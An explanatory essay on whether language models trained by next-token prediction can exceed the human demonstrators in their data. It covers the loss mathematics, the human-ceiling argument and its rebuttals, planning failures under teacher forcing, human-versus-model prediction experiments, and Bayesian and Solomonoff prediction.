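# Can next-token prediction produce abilities beyond the human demonstrations in the training data?

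## What next-token prediction is and what would count as going beyond the data

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well on a huge body of writing, most of it by people. Since the program learns by imitating human writing, its abilities might be limited to those of the writers. Whether they are depends on what the prediction task rewards and on what counts as going beyond the writers.

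### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most developers derive their tokens by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use the example string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol d gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On text from the internet, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are single tokens.

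A model predicts one token at a time, yet this fixes a probability for the text as a whole. For a text of three tokens,

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given", and a longer text simply adds factors. The equation is an identity of probability theory, with no approximation in it. A program with the right next-token probabilities would therefore also have the right probability for every complete letter, proof or chess game. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" does not by itself imply short-sightedness.

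The score for a prediction is its surprise, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1/8 gives three. The average surprise over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training changes the parameters to lower it.

For the text "The cat sat", a model might give "The" a probability of 1/2 as the first token, "cat" 1/8 after "The", and "sat" 1/4 after "The cat". The surprises are then 1, 3 and 2 bits, for a total of 6 bits and an average loss of 2 bits per token. The probability of the whole text gives the same total, since 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/64 and the base-2 logarithm of 64 is 6.

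How low could the loss go? Look at the third token alone, and suppose that after "The cat" people write "sat" half of the time, "slept" a quarter and "ran" a quarter. Even a predictor that had these proportions exactly right would average 1.5 bits of surprise (½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2). This is the entropy of the data. Now let the model give "sat" 1/4, "slept" 1/4 and "ran" 1/2. Its average surprise is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits. The extra quarter of a bit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, a measure of how far off the model's probabilities are, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. In general,

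cross-entropy loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data,

a relation that appears as a formal proposition in *Unraveling Syntax* (2025). The entropy is a floor, the "irreducible loss" in the terms of *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), because no change to the model can affect it. Lowering the loss thus means lowering the divergence, and the ideal model reproduces the data's own probabilities. Baptista and colleagues attach a condition to this: the family of models under training must be rich enough to contain the true probabilities.

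An "ideal" model here is one that predicts each continuation as often as it occurs in the text, even when the continuation is false. Suppose that three in ten texts that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". The ideal model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 1 would always answer correctly, but its loss would be infinite the first time "Sydney" came next in the text.

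The loss does not determine how a model computes its probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but a person doing sums is not thinking about reproduction. The essay cites a team at the AI company Anthropic that studied how the company's model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The team found that Claude represents features of the task as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation. The name "next-token predictor" therefore describes the model's training objective and indicates very little about how complex its internal computation is.

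### From a predictor to an answer

A model trained only in this way is called a base model. Given a question, it produces text that tends to follow such a question in documents, which may be an answer or more questions. Developers therefore usually train it further. One method, fine-tuning, keeps the same loss and changes only the texts. Reward training, also called reinforcement learning, changes the objective. The model produces texts, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable.

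*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple case of reward training. For each mathematics question, the model produced 16 answers, a program compared the final results with the known solution, and the update favoured answers that scored above their group's average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such an algorithm as raising "the likelihood of behaviors that are correlated with correct answers". The scores may add information that is not in the human text, so a model's abilities after reward training are poor evidence for what next-token prediction can do.

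Any of these models outputs only probabilities, so a program must use them to produce text. In sampling, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt (the user's text), and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and then dividing by the sum so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 1/2, squaring the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 gives 1/4, 1/16, 1/16, and dividing by their sum gives 2/3, 1/6, 1/6. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Baptista and colleagues point out that greedy decoding may not find the most probable text as a whole, because an unlikely first token can lead to a much more likely continuation.

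The choice of decoding method can greatly affect accuracy. The ideal model in the Australian example names the wrong capital in 30% of its answers at temperature 1 and never under greedy decoding, even though the model and its loss are the same in both cases.

Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so earlier steps can influence the answer, but those steps can be unsound. Baptista and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen-2.5 with three billion parameters, a puzzle about a man who drives from New York to Philadelphia one morning and returns by the same route the next, leaving and arriving at the same times. They asked whether he must pass some point at the same time on both days. The model correctly answered "Yes" when restricted to one word. When told to explain its answer step by step, it wrote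 a long argument from the intermediate-value theorem that wrongly had the man finish both journeys in the same city.

### The human-ceiling argument

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the natural assumption that a model trained only to match human output can, at best, equal a human expert. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same idea with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who answered that a good enough predictor might extrapolate how a person wiser than anyone in its data would behave. DeepSeek-AI makes the narrower claim that when a model is trained on human-written reasoning, its performance is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". This was partly why the laboratory went straight to training with rewards.

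Written out, the human-ceiling argument runs:

1. The training text shows human performance.
2. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text.
3. A model whose probabilities match those of the text performs no better than the people who wrote it.

Therefore a model trained on next-token prediction performs, at most, at the human level.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which usually goes unstated. The second premise is a mathematical result that holds for the ideal model. The third is about scores on tasks, which are not part of the loss, so it is a separate claim, though it is easy to mistake for a restatement of the second.

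There is a setting in which the third premise is provably true. Zhang and colleagues assume that several experts all face the same questions, and that each is equally likely to have written any given answer in the data. The ideal model is then the plain average of the experts. If two contestants in a quiz score 60% and 80%, a half-and-half mixture of their answers scores 70% on average, and no such mixture can beat the better contestant. The argument is thus no mere confusion. Anyone who rejects its conclusion owes an account of which assumption fails, and the replies differ on this point:

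| Line of attack | Premise denied | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a text can be harder than writing it | 1 | Texts record facts and finished results that their writers could not have predicted from the preceding words |
| The model infers who is writing | 3, in part | A prompt can call up the best writers in place of the average one, though the best may remain the limit |
| Errors cancel, or the right expert answers | 3 | Low temperature alters the probabilities before use, and experts write more about what they know |
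| The model combines knowledge from several people | 3 | On a question that nobody wrote about, there are no probabilities to match |
| The model gets more computation per answer | 3 | Long working and repeated attempts can reach answers that one quick continuation misses |
| The model learns from consequences | 2, as a description of the training | A reward takes the place of the match with human text as the target |

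Researchers can also test a model without relying on the premises, by giving it questions whose answers were in no training text and checking whether it scores higher than human experts.

### Five meanings of "beyond"

The conclusion is less precise than the premises, because "the human level" could mean the level of any of several different humans. A demonstrator here is a person whose text or moves are in the training data. The least demanding way to go beyond the demonstrations is to do better than the average demonstrator. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model produced by the 16-answer procedure, meets this standard if competitors are used as the comparison. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human participants. Rewards produced this rise, so it doesn't show that prediction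 alone would have reached the same accuracy.

Beating the best demonstrator at a given task is much harder. A model achieves this, called transcendence, when its average score exceeds that of the best single expert behind its data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on transcripts of chess games between players rated no higher than a set cutoff. The models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third model, with a cutoff of 1500, did not surpass its sources.

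A model may also be broader than any one person without being better than the specialists. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that converses with equal competence about cryptography, international law and the work of Dostoevsky. A cryptographer might still beat it at cryptography. Breadth of this kind is a modest claim, since a good library also covers many subjects. But if a single exam covers all three subjects, it becomes a claim that the model would outscore the best human demonstrator. I suspect much of the disagreement over whether chatbots are "already superhuman" is about which exam to use.

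A fourth possibility is that the model gives an answer that nobody in the data had. For example, one person may know who wrote a book and another may know where that author was born, but neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues built such questions from a network of facts that had the structure of a real database but used invented names, so the model could not have seen the facts before. They divided the facts among simulated experts and asked the model questions that required one fact from each of two experts. No single expert could have answered except by luck. A reader with both experts' texts could have worked out the answer, so this kind of success goes beyond the individual writers but not necessarily beyond what people could do.

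The fifth meaning is being better than people at the training task itself, predicting text. Language models passed this mark years ago. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

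Much of the models' advantage over people in predicting text comes from memory. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which a reader can complete only by knowing that he was born in Tupelo. They estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also retain the exact wording of earlier pages, which readers do not. A model's loss can therefore fall below that of human predictors, because the lower limit is the entropy of the text, which is well below human loss.

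Skill at predicting text is a poor guide to skill at the tasks the text is about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a model may predict text better than people do because it stores more general knowledge, yet still plan badly. Predicting text also differs from writing it, because a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must assign the right probabilities to all the plausible ones, including those that depend on details no reader would notice. Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even the small version of GPT-2 at predicting web text, although people write more coherent prose than GPT-2 does.

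## Is predicting a person harder than being that person?

The human-ceiling argument starts from the premise that the training text shows human performance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged this premise in a short essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that a writer only has to produce a text, whereas a predictor has to anticipate each of its words from the ones before. This can take more knowledge or computation than writing the text did. One commenter under the essay described skilled Google engineers who believed that even huge networks must stop at human-level intelligence, because the internet is at that level, and who changed their minds after hearing one of Yudkowsky's examples.

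### Texts that are easy to write and hard to predict

The simplest case is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. To produce the entry "8633, 89, 97", the writer picked 89 and 97, multiplied them and put the answer first. A predictor that has seen only "8633" must factor it to know that 89 comes next. This is easy for a four-digit number, but if the primes are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time, even though it can still multiply them in an instant.

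The example that persuaded the engineers uses hashes. A hash function turns a text, the plaintext, into a short scrambled string, the hash. Computing the hash takes almost no time, but there is no known shortcut for recovering an arbitrary plaintext from a good hash. Anyone can therefore write a list of hashes, each followed by a plaintext that nobody could predict from it.

Both cases rely on a one-way function. A function f is one-way if a fast algorithm can compute f(x) for every x, but every fast algorithm for finding an input that produces f(x) fails on almost all randomly chosen x. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography depends on likely candidates.

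The asymmetry has an exact cost in bits. Let x be a random string of 128 binary digits, and let f be a one-way function that gives a different 128-digit output for each input. Whichever string comes first costs any predictor 128 bits of surprise, because nothing before it gives a hint. The cost of the second string depends on the order and on the predictor:

| Order in the text | Loss with unlimited computation | Loss for a fast predictor |
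|---|---|---|
| x, then f(x) | 128 + 0 = 128 bits | 128 + 0 = 128 bits |
| f(x), then x | 128 + 0 = 128 bits | 128 + about 128 = about 256 bits |

The entropy is 128 bits in both rows because the probability of a pair does not depend on which half comes first. The extra 128 bits in the last cell are all divergence, and a predictor could remove them only by inverting f. Yet the writers of both rows did the same work. The first premise fails for text like the second row's, because such text contains correct answers that its writer could not have worked out from the preceding words.

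Yudkowsky did not expect any GPT to factor large numbers, but he used the example to show that a predictor may need to be more capable than the process it predicts. Tom Shlomi, a commenter, pointed out that ordinary texts also often give an outcome before the events that led to it, such as chess records that name the winner before listing the moves. He argued that a good enough predictor would play at a superhuman level if the prompt said that its side wins. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that a model of human games could ever match a chess program built to win.

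A simple calculation suggests that the announcement helps, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that players in some position choose a good move and a bad move equally often, and win 60% of games after the good one and 40% after the bad one. The good move then appears in 60% of the games they won, so the announcement raises its probability from 50% to 60%. Gains like this can accumulate over a game, but the announcement only changes the probabilities of moves that people already play.

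Other texts are hard to predict because they report facts. Scientists run an experiment and write down the result, which a predictor has to guess. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a medical example. A report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors and continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The model has to predict the next word without the laboratory result that the doctor had. If it gives "elevated" a probability of 0.7 and "normal" 0.2, and the next word is "normal", its loss is 2.3 bits, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to make "normal" more likely in that context.

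*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, describes a variation on this in which doctors write case histories of a disease that none of them understands. In these histories, bat farmers arrive with a cough and later develop a fever. A model that predicted the histories accurately would have learned something about the disease that the doctors did not know.

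The medical cases are better evidence than the hashes for the claim that prediction can reward useful knowledge, because in the medical cases even partial understanding lowers the loss. But some facts can't be predicted from the preceding text. If nothing in the report bears on the ammonia level, a model can do no better than to give each result a probability equal to its frequency. The ammonia level then adds to the entropy of the data, and a more intelligent model would predict it no better.

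Predicting a person can also be harder because the model has less time to work. A person may spend an hour on the verses of a rap battle, while Yudkowsky put GPT-4's computation for the next token at perhaps 200 serial steps. As one reply noted, people also rap on the spot. The comparison also overstates the gap because the predictor sees each finished line before it has to predict the next. Still, a commenter under the companion post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* similarly argued that a writer may think for a very long time, while the model has a small, fixed amount of computation for each token, at least if it cannot write out intermediate steps first. This limit makes prediction harder than writing, but it is also a reason to expect the model to fail at prediction. Am I Stronger Yet's *Process vs. Product* adds that developers train models on finished books and not on the drafting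 and editing that produced them, so the training text leaves out much of the writer's work.

A model can predict a person's mistakes without being prone to them, just as an actress who knows someone well can play that person's blunders without sharing them. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who wrote a reply to Yudkowsky, divided errors into systematic and random ones. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process that produced it. Individual random errors can't be predicted. If a typist hits a wrong key once in a hundred times for no discernible reason, the best predictor gives the slip a probability of 1% and incurs a loss of 6.6 bits whenever it happens. A model can also predict an error without knowing the truth. If people often name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model can learn to predict that mistake from its frequency alone, without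 any record of Canberra.

### What the difficulty of the task implies

Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from these cases, calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs' training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text does not limit a system to human intelligence, but he rejected the comparison because brains also work partly by predicting what the senses will deliver, and that task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, which took a mental model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten also describes the brain's prediction of its next sense-data as a close, though inexact, analogue of next-token prediction. If perfect performance at either task would require understanding everything that can be understood, neither is harder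 than the other.

Kulveit also denied that we can infer much from the lowest possible loss about what a real system will learn. Some people are motivated to predict lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. What a system achieves depends on its data, architecture and resources, and it has to use those resources where they reduce error the most.

In another reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that picks at random still wins a third of the time, so we can't judge the ability of a program with a 33% win rate by the difficulty of perfect play. For the same reason, Christiano thought that matching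 GPT-4's loss on its own task was probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

These objections do not rule out a more modest claim. In the later discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a reader restated the argument as saying that the prediction objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky had similarly explained his own phrase to mean that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He also endorsed a paraphrase saying that this is true of nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Kulveit said he did not dispute the broad argument. One reviewer complained that this was a retreat from a bold claim to a safe one, and added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024 because developers had stopped training models on human text alone.

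The modest claim is enough to show that the loss still rewards improvement beyond the human level. It doesn't show that a model will improve that far, and *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that nobody knows whether language models will learn the patterns needed to automate science.

Christiano asked whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or reaches good conclusions by reproducing the steps of human reasoning. The loss does not answer this question. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of a news story's outcome with the outcome it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought each method was better in some respects. To the extent that models depend on copied reasoning, human text may limit them in practice even though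 the loss does not.

### How strong the reward is

Suppose a skill beyond human level matters for one token in a million and reduces the loss by 5 bits each time, as when the probability of the right token rises from 1/64 to 1/2. The average loss falls by 0.000005 bits per token, far too little to notice on a chart of training progress. But a training run of 10 trillion tokens contains 10 million such tokens, so the skill reduces the total loss by 50 million bits.

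The total matters for data compression. Fifty million bits is about 6 megabytes, so a program that captured the skill in less space than that would shorten the description of the whole text, even counting the program's own length. The average is closer to the signal a training algorithm receives. At each step, the algorithm uses a batch of text to estimate which small changes to the parameters would lower the average loss. A batch of 4 million tokens would contain about four that require the skill, and their influence on the update is mixed with that of all the other tokens.

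More common patterns also compete for the same parameters. An improvement of 0.01 bits on one token in twenty lowers the average loss by 0.0005 bits, a hundred times as much as learning the rare skill does. A small model should therefore gain more from improving its grammar and punctuation. As a larger model exhausts these common improvements, rare skills account for more of the loss it can still remove. The rare skill may also share most of its parts with other skills, in which case it would need far fewer extra parameters than the calculation suggests.

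The training loss weights every token equally, regardless of its importance to people. Ward A, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model's knowledge would look at the next word, "Kenya", but the loss counts "rainy" and "capital" just as heavily. Ward A inferred that tests designed around human interests greatly underestimate these models, which have to predict everything else as well. Equal weighting also helps explain why a low loss is a poor guide to reasoning, since difficult reasoning may be needed to predict only a small share of tokens.

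The size of a possible improvement in prediction also matters less if no small change to the model can achieve any of it. A model could save 128 bits on each hash in the table, over 25 times the saving in the rare-skill example, but a method that is nearly right saves none. By contrast, a slightly better understanding of liver disease immediately makes the prediction of ammonia levels a little better.

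### A rewarded skill that training failed to find

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan built a puzzle in which every example included a large reward for the skill, but the models still did not learn it. They attribute this to teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, never from its own guesses.

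Bachmann and Nagarajan ask whether training can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place. This differs from the more familiar criticism that errors accumulate as a model generates text. A model that errs independently on 1% of tokens will make at least one error in 87% of 200-token answers. But such a model may have learned the task well, and a program that checks its steps and backtracks could correct the answer.

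Their puzzle is a map in which several paths lead outwards from one starting point. The model gets a shuffled list of the links, the start and a goal, and must write the path from the start to the goal. For example, if the links are 7→12, 12→30, 7→45 and 45→9, the start is 7 and the goal is 9, then the answer is 7, 45, 9. Only the step from 7 to 45 requires looking ahead, because 7 also leads to 12. After writing 45, the model can find 9 by looking up the one link that leaves 45. Working backwards from the goal is easy, because each point after the start has only one link leading into it.

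The researchers trained a small Transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 such maps. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random, with about 50% accuracy for two paths and 20% for five.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step. The models then followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Because teacher forcing supplies the correct previous point during training, a model can look up each later point, and it then stops learning anything about planning from those points. Bachmann and Nagarajan named this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

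The model can therefore learn to look ahead only from the first step. With five paths, a model that guesses at random has a loss of 2.3 bits there on every map, so learning to look ahead would reduce the loss substantially. But the model has to chain several lookups correctly, and getting most of them right does not improve the guess, so training has no partial progress to guide it. If there are 10 candidate operations at each of 5 stages, only one of the 100,000 combinations lowers the loss.

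Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, they learned the task under ordinary teacher forcing. The researchers also removed the shortcut by replacing the correct earlier points with uninformative dummy tokens. Most models then could not fit even the training examples, but on some of the easier maps they learned to solve new examples. The architecture could therefore represent a solution, and training could find it if the answers came in a different order or the shortcut was removed.

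Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same problem affects story-writing, where an author must settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later paper on the puzzle, calls this extension to more complex planning a conjecture and reports that training with dummy tokens did not work consistently. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Anthropic research in which Claude planned more than one word ahead, which is evidence against a general inability to plan. The 2024 experiment used small models and a single artificial task, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do, but it does refute the assumption that training will find any skill that lowers the loss.

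### People and models at the same task

Researchers have also compared people and models directly at prediction. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess English text letter by letter to measure the redundancy of English. Guesses about letters are hard to convert into guesses about tokens.

In a much-cited comparison from 2020, Steve Omohundro gave a perplexity of about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3, which seemed to show that people predict text better. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so these figures correspond to losses of about 3.6 and 4.4 bits per word. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study whose participants rated how human sentences sounded and did not predict any words. The researchers had then extended a fitted curve far beyond their data. The human and GPT-3 figures also came from different collections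 of text.

In experiments, language models have guessed the next word more accurately than people. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found in 2022 that the pooled guesses of 50 people were right for 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. People scored a similar 29% on web text in the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, under conditions that were fairly favourable to them. Participants saw the correct token after every guess, and the researchers discarded cases, such as line breaks, that participants could not enter on the website.

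Counting correct guesses tests only a predictor's top choice, but the loss also depends on the other probabilities. No one can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so the same researchers devised a second game. A participant saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one from the small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. This gives the ratio of the participant's probabilities for the two tokens, and comparing the true token with every other token in this way would give its probability. For example, if there are only three possible tokens, and a person considers one of the others twice as likely as the true token and the other equally likely, the person's probability for the true token is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1) = 1/4. With the full vocabulary, the researchers compared only a sample of tokens and corrected for how GPT-2 had chosen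 them.

The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated loss was higher than that of the small GPT-2. This result is less secure than the first because it covers only 120 passages and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. They could also choose from only 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and the method severely penalises people who know what is likely but estimate its probability poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that they have no precise measure of human perplexity. They think some people could beat medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

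More recent studies mostly test whether models make the same predictions as people, using the cloze task, in which participants supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT reproduced the variety of human answers rather poorly. In *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024), GPT-2, RoBERTa and Pythia gave far lower probabilities to next words than the human answers implied. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) examines which properties of a model bring it closer to human answers, and points out that models can assign probabilities to words that no participant thought of. People's answers are a poor guide to how likely such words are, since according to Oh and Linzen, distinguishing between two unlikely words would take many millions of participants.

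A model can predict the next token well without matching human guesses, because the target is what the author wrote, and the author knew things that a guesser does not. Oh and Linzen describe how better prediction in earlier language models went with a closer match to how long people spend reading each word, while in studies from about 2022 onwards, the more accurate models matched human reading less well.

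They attribute the reversal largely to the models' better memory, so the advantage on ordinary web text may have little to do with the kind of inference Yudkowsky had in mind. A more direct test of that inference would use passages such as the ammonia report and compare the models with doctors who have read the same case notes but not the laboratory result.

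## Prediction as inference about the source of a text

A sentence that begins "The most likely diagnosis is" may come from a specialist or a first-year student, and the next word depends partly on which of them is writing. A language model is usually not told who the author is and has only the clues in the text so far, such as vocabulary, spelling and earlier mistakes. Probability theory specifies how the best possible predictor would use these clues. This matters for the human-ceiling argument because it shows whose performance an ideal model reproduces at each point in a text.

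### The posterior-weighted mixture

Suppose that each text comes from a single source. Source i writes a share wᵢ of all the texts (its weight) and produces the text x with probability Pᵢ(x). The probability that a text in the data begins with x is then a mixture of the sources:

Q(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

The ideal model reproduces the data's own probabilities. It therefore gives the next token b the probability of x followed by b, divided by the probability of x. Writing out both mixtures gives

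Q(b | x) = Q(xb) / Q(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ(x) × Pᵢ(b | x), where πᵢ(x) = wᵢPᵢ(x) / Q(x).

By Bayes's rule, πᵢ(x) is the posterior probability that source i wrote x. The best next-token prediction is thus an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by these probabilities. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that this average minimises the expected loss. They add that every new token changes the weights, so the average only looks static.

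For example, suppose 20% of the people who fill in a quiz sheet are experts, who get 90% of the questions right, and the rest are novices, who get 30% right. Each person's answers are independent of one another. The first answer on a sheet is right with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

An expert gives a right answer with probability 0.9 and a novice with probability 0.3, so each right answer triples the odds that the author is an expert. Each wrong answer divides the odds by seven, because a novice is seven times as likely to give one. The odds start at 1 to 4, and two right answers raise them to 9 to 4, a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. The next answer is then right with probability 9/13 × 0.9 + 4/13 × 0.3 ≈ 0.72.

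| Answers so far | Probability that the author is an expert | Probability that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| One right | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Two right | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Five right | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| One wrong | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Two wrong | 0.005 | 0.30 |

So the ideal predictor gives worse answers when the text already contains errors. It has the same information about the experts' answers as before, but people who miss two questions are nearly always novices, and its task is to predict what the writer of this text will write next.

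The model's own errors have the same effect, because each sampled answer becomes part of the text. At temperature 1, the ideal model gets its first answer wrong 58% of the time, and its second answer is then right 32% of the time. If the first answer is right, the second is right 56% of the time. Averaged over many generated sheets, the second answer is still right 42% of the time. Under the formula for text, the model's own answers count as evidence about the source. Ortega and colleagues use a different rule for systems that act. Such a system chooses its action without knowing the source, so the action is no evidence about the source, and the system should update only on what it observes in response.

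### What it costs not to know the author

How much worse does the mixture predict than someone who knew the author from the start? Every term in Q(x) is positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. If source k wrote the text, then

Q(x) ≥ wₖPₖ(x).

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of both sides turns these probabilities into bits of surprise and reverses the inequality:

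surprise under the mixture ≤ surprise under source k + log₂(1/wₖ).

The extra loss, known as regret, is therefore at most log₂(1/wₖ) bits for the whole text, however long it is. For one author among a billion equally likely ones, the limit is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30 bits. This limit works out to 0.03 bits per token over a text of 1,000 tokens but 3 bits per token over a text of ten, so the bound is weak for short texts.

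In the quiz, not knowing that the author is an expert adds at most log₂(1/0.2) = 2.3 bits of surprise, and for a novice the limit is 0.3 bits. If an expert's first two answers are right, the surprise is 0.3 bits for someone who knows the author is an expert and 2.1 bits for the mixture, a difference of 1.8 bits.

A predictor that never updated its weights on expert and novice authors would do much worse on long sheets. If it always gave a right answer the probability 0.42, it would lose 0.74 bits per answer on experts' sheets and 0.04 on novices' sheets, compared with someone who knew which kind of author wrote the sheet. The average loss is 0.18 bits per answer, or 18 bits over 100 questions. The mixture, which does update, has an average extra loss of at most 0.72 bits over the whole sheet. Training on long texts therefore strongly favors models that pick up differences between authors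 that affect many tokens.

Ortega and colleagues note that the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true source, although the posterior over authors may not converge. For example, if two people write in exactly the same way, no amount of text will show which of them wrote it, but the predictions are the same for either author.

### All computable sources

These results assume a known list of sources with known weights. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that includes every source a computer could simulate. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, regards this as completing the Bayesian framework because it supplies the hypotheses and their initial weights.

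Solomonoff's predictor, M, is defined using a general-purpose computer that reads an endless series of coin flips as its program. M gives a text x the probability that the computer's output begins with x. The coin flips produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves a program's weight. Ortega and colleagues illustrate why the weights matter with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number could be 5, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 also fits the first four numbers and gives 29 as the fifth. M gives 5 a higher probability because counting takes a shorter program than computing the formula.

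Let μ be the true source and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Then M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes this inequality as the central ingredient of the convergence proof. By the same step as before, M's total extra loss is at most K(μ) bits. If the shortest program for a source took up a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the extra loss over a sequence of a trillion tokens would average at most 0.008 bits per token. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that choosing a different general-purpose computer changes the bound only by a constant.

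Marcus Hutter also proved a bound on how far the predicted probabilities can be from the true ones. It uses the squared Hellinger distance. To calculate this, take the difference between the square roots of the two probabilities for each possible next token, square it, and add up the squares. The distance is zero when the predicted and true probabilities match. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents the result for any mixture that contains the true source. Over an endless text, the expected distances add up to at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source in the mixture. If the source is one of a billion equally weighted authors, the limit is 20.7. Predicting 50% for a yes-or-no event whose true probability is 80% gives a distance of about 0.1, so errors that large can occur, on average, at no more than about 200 tokens, however long the text.

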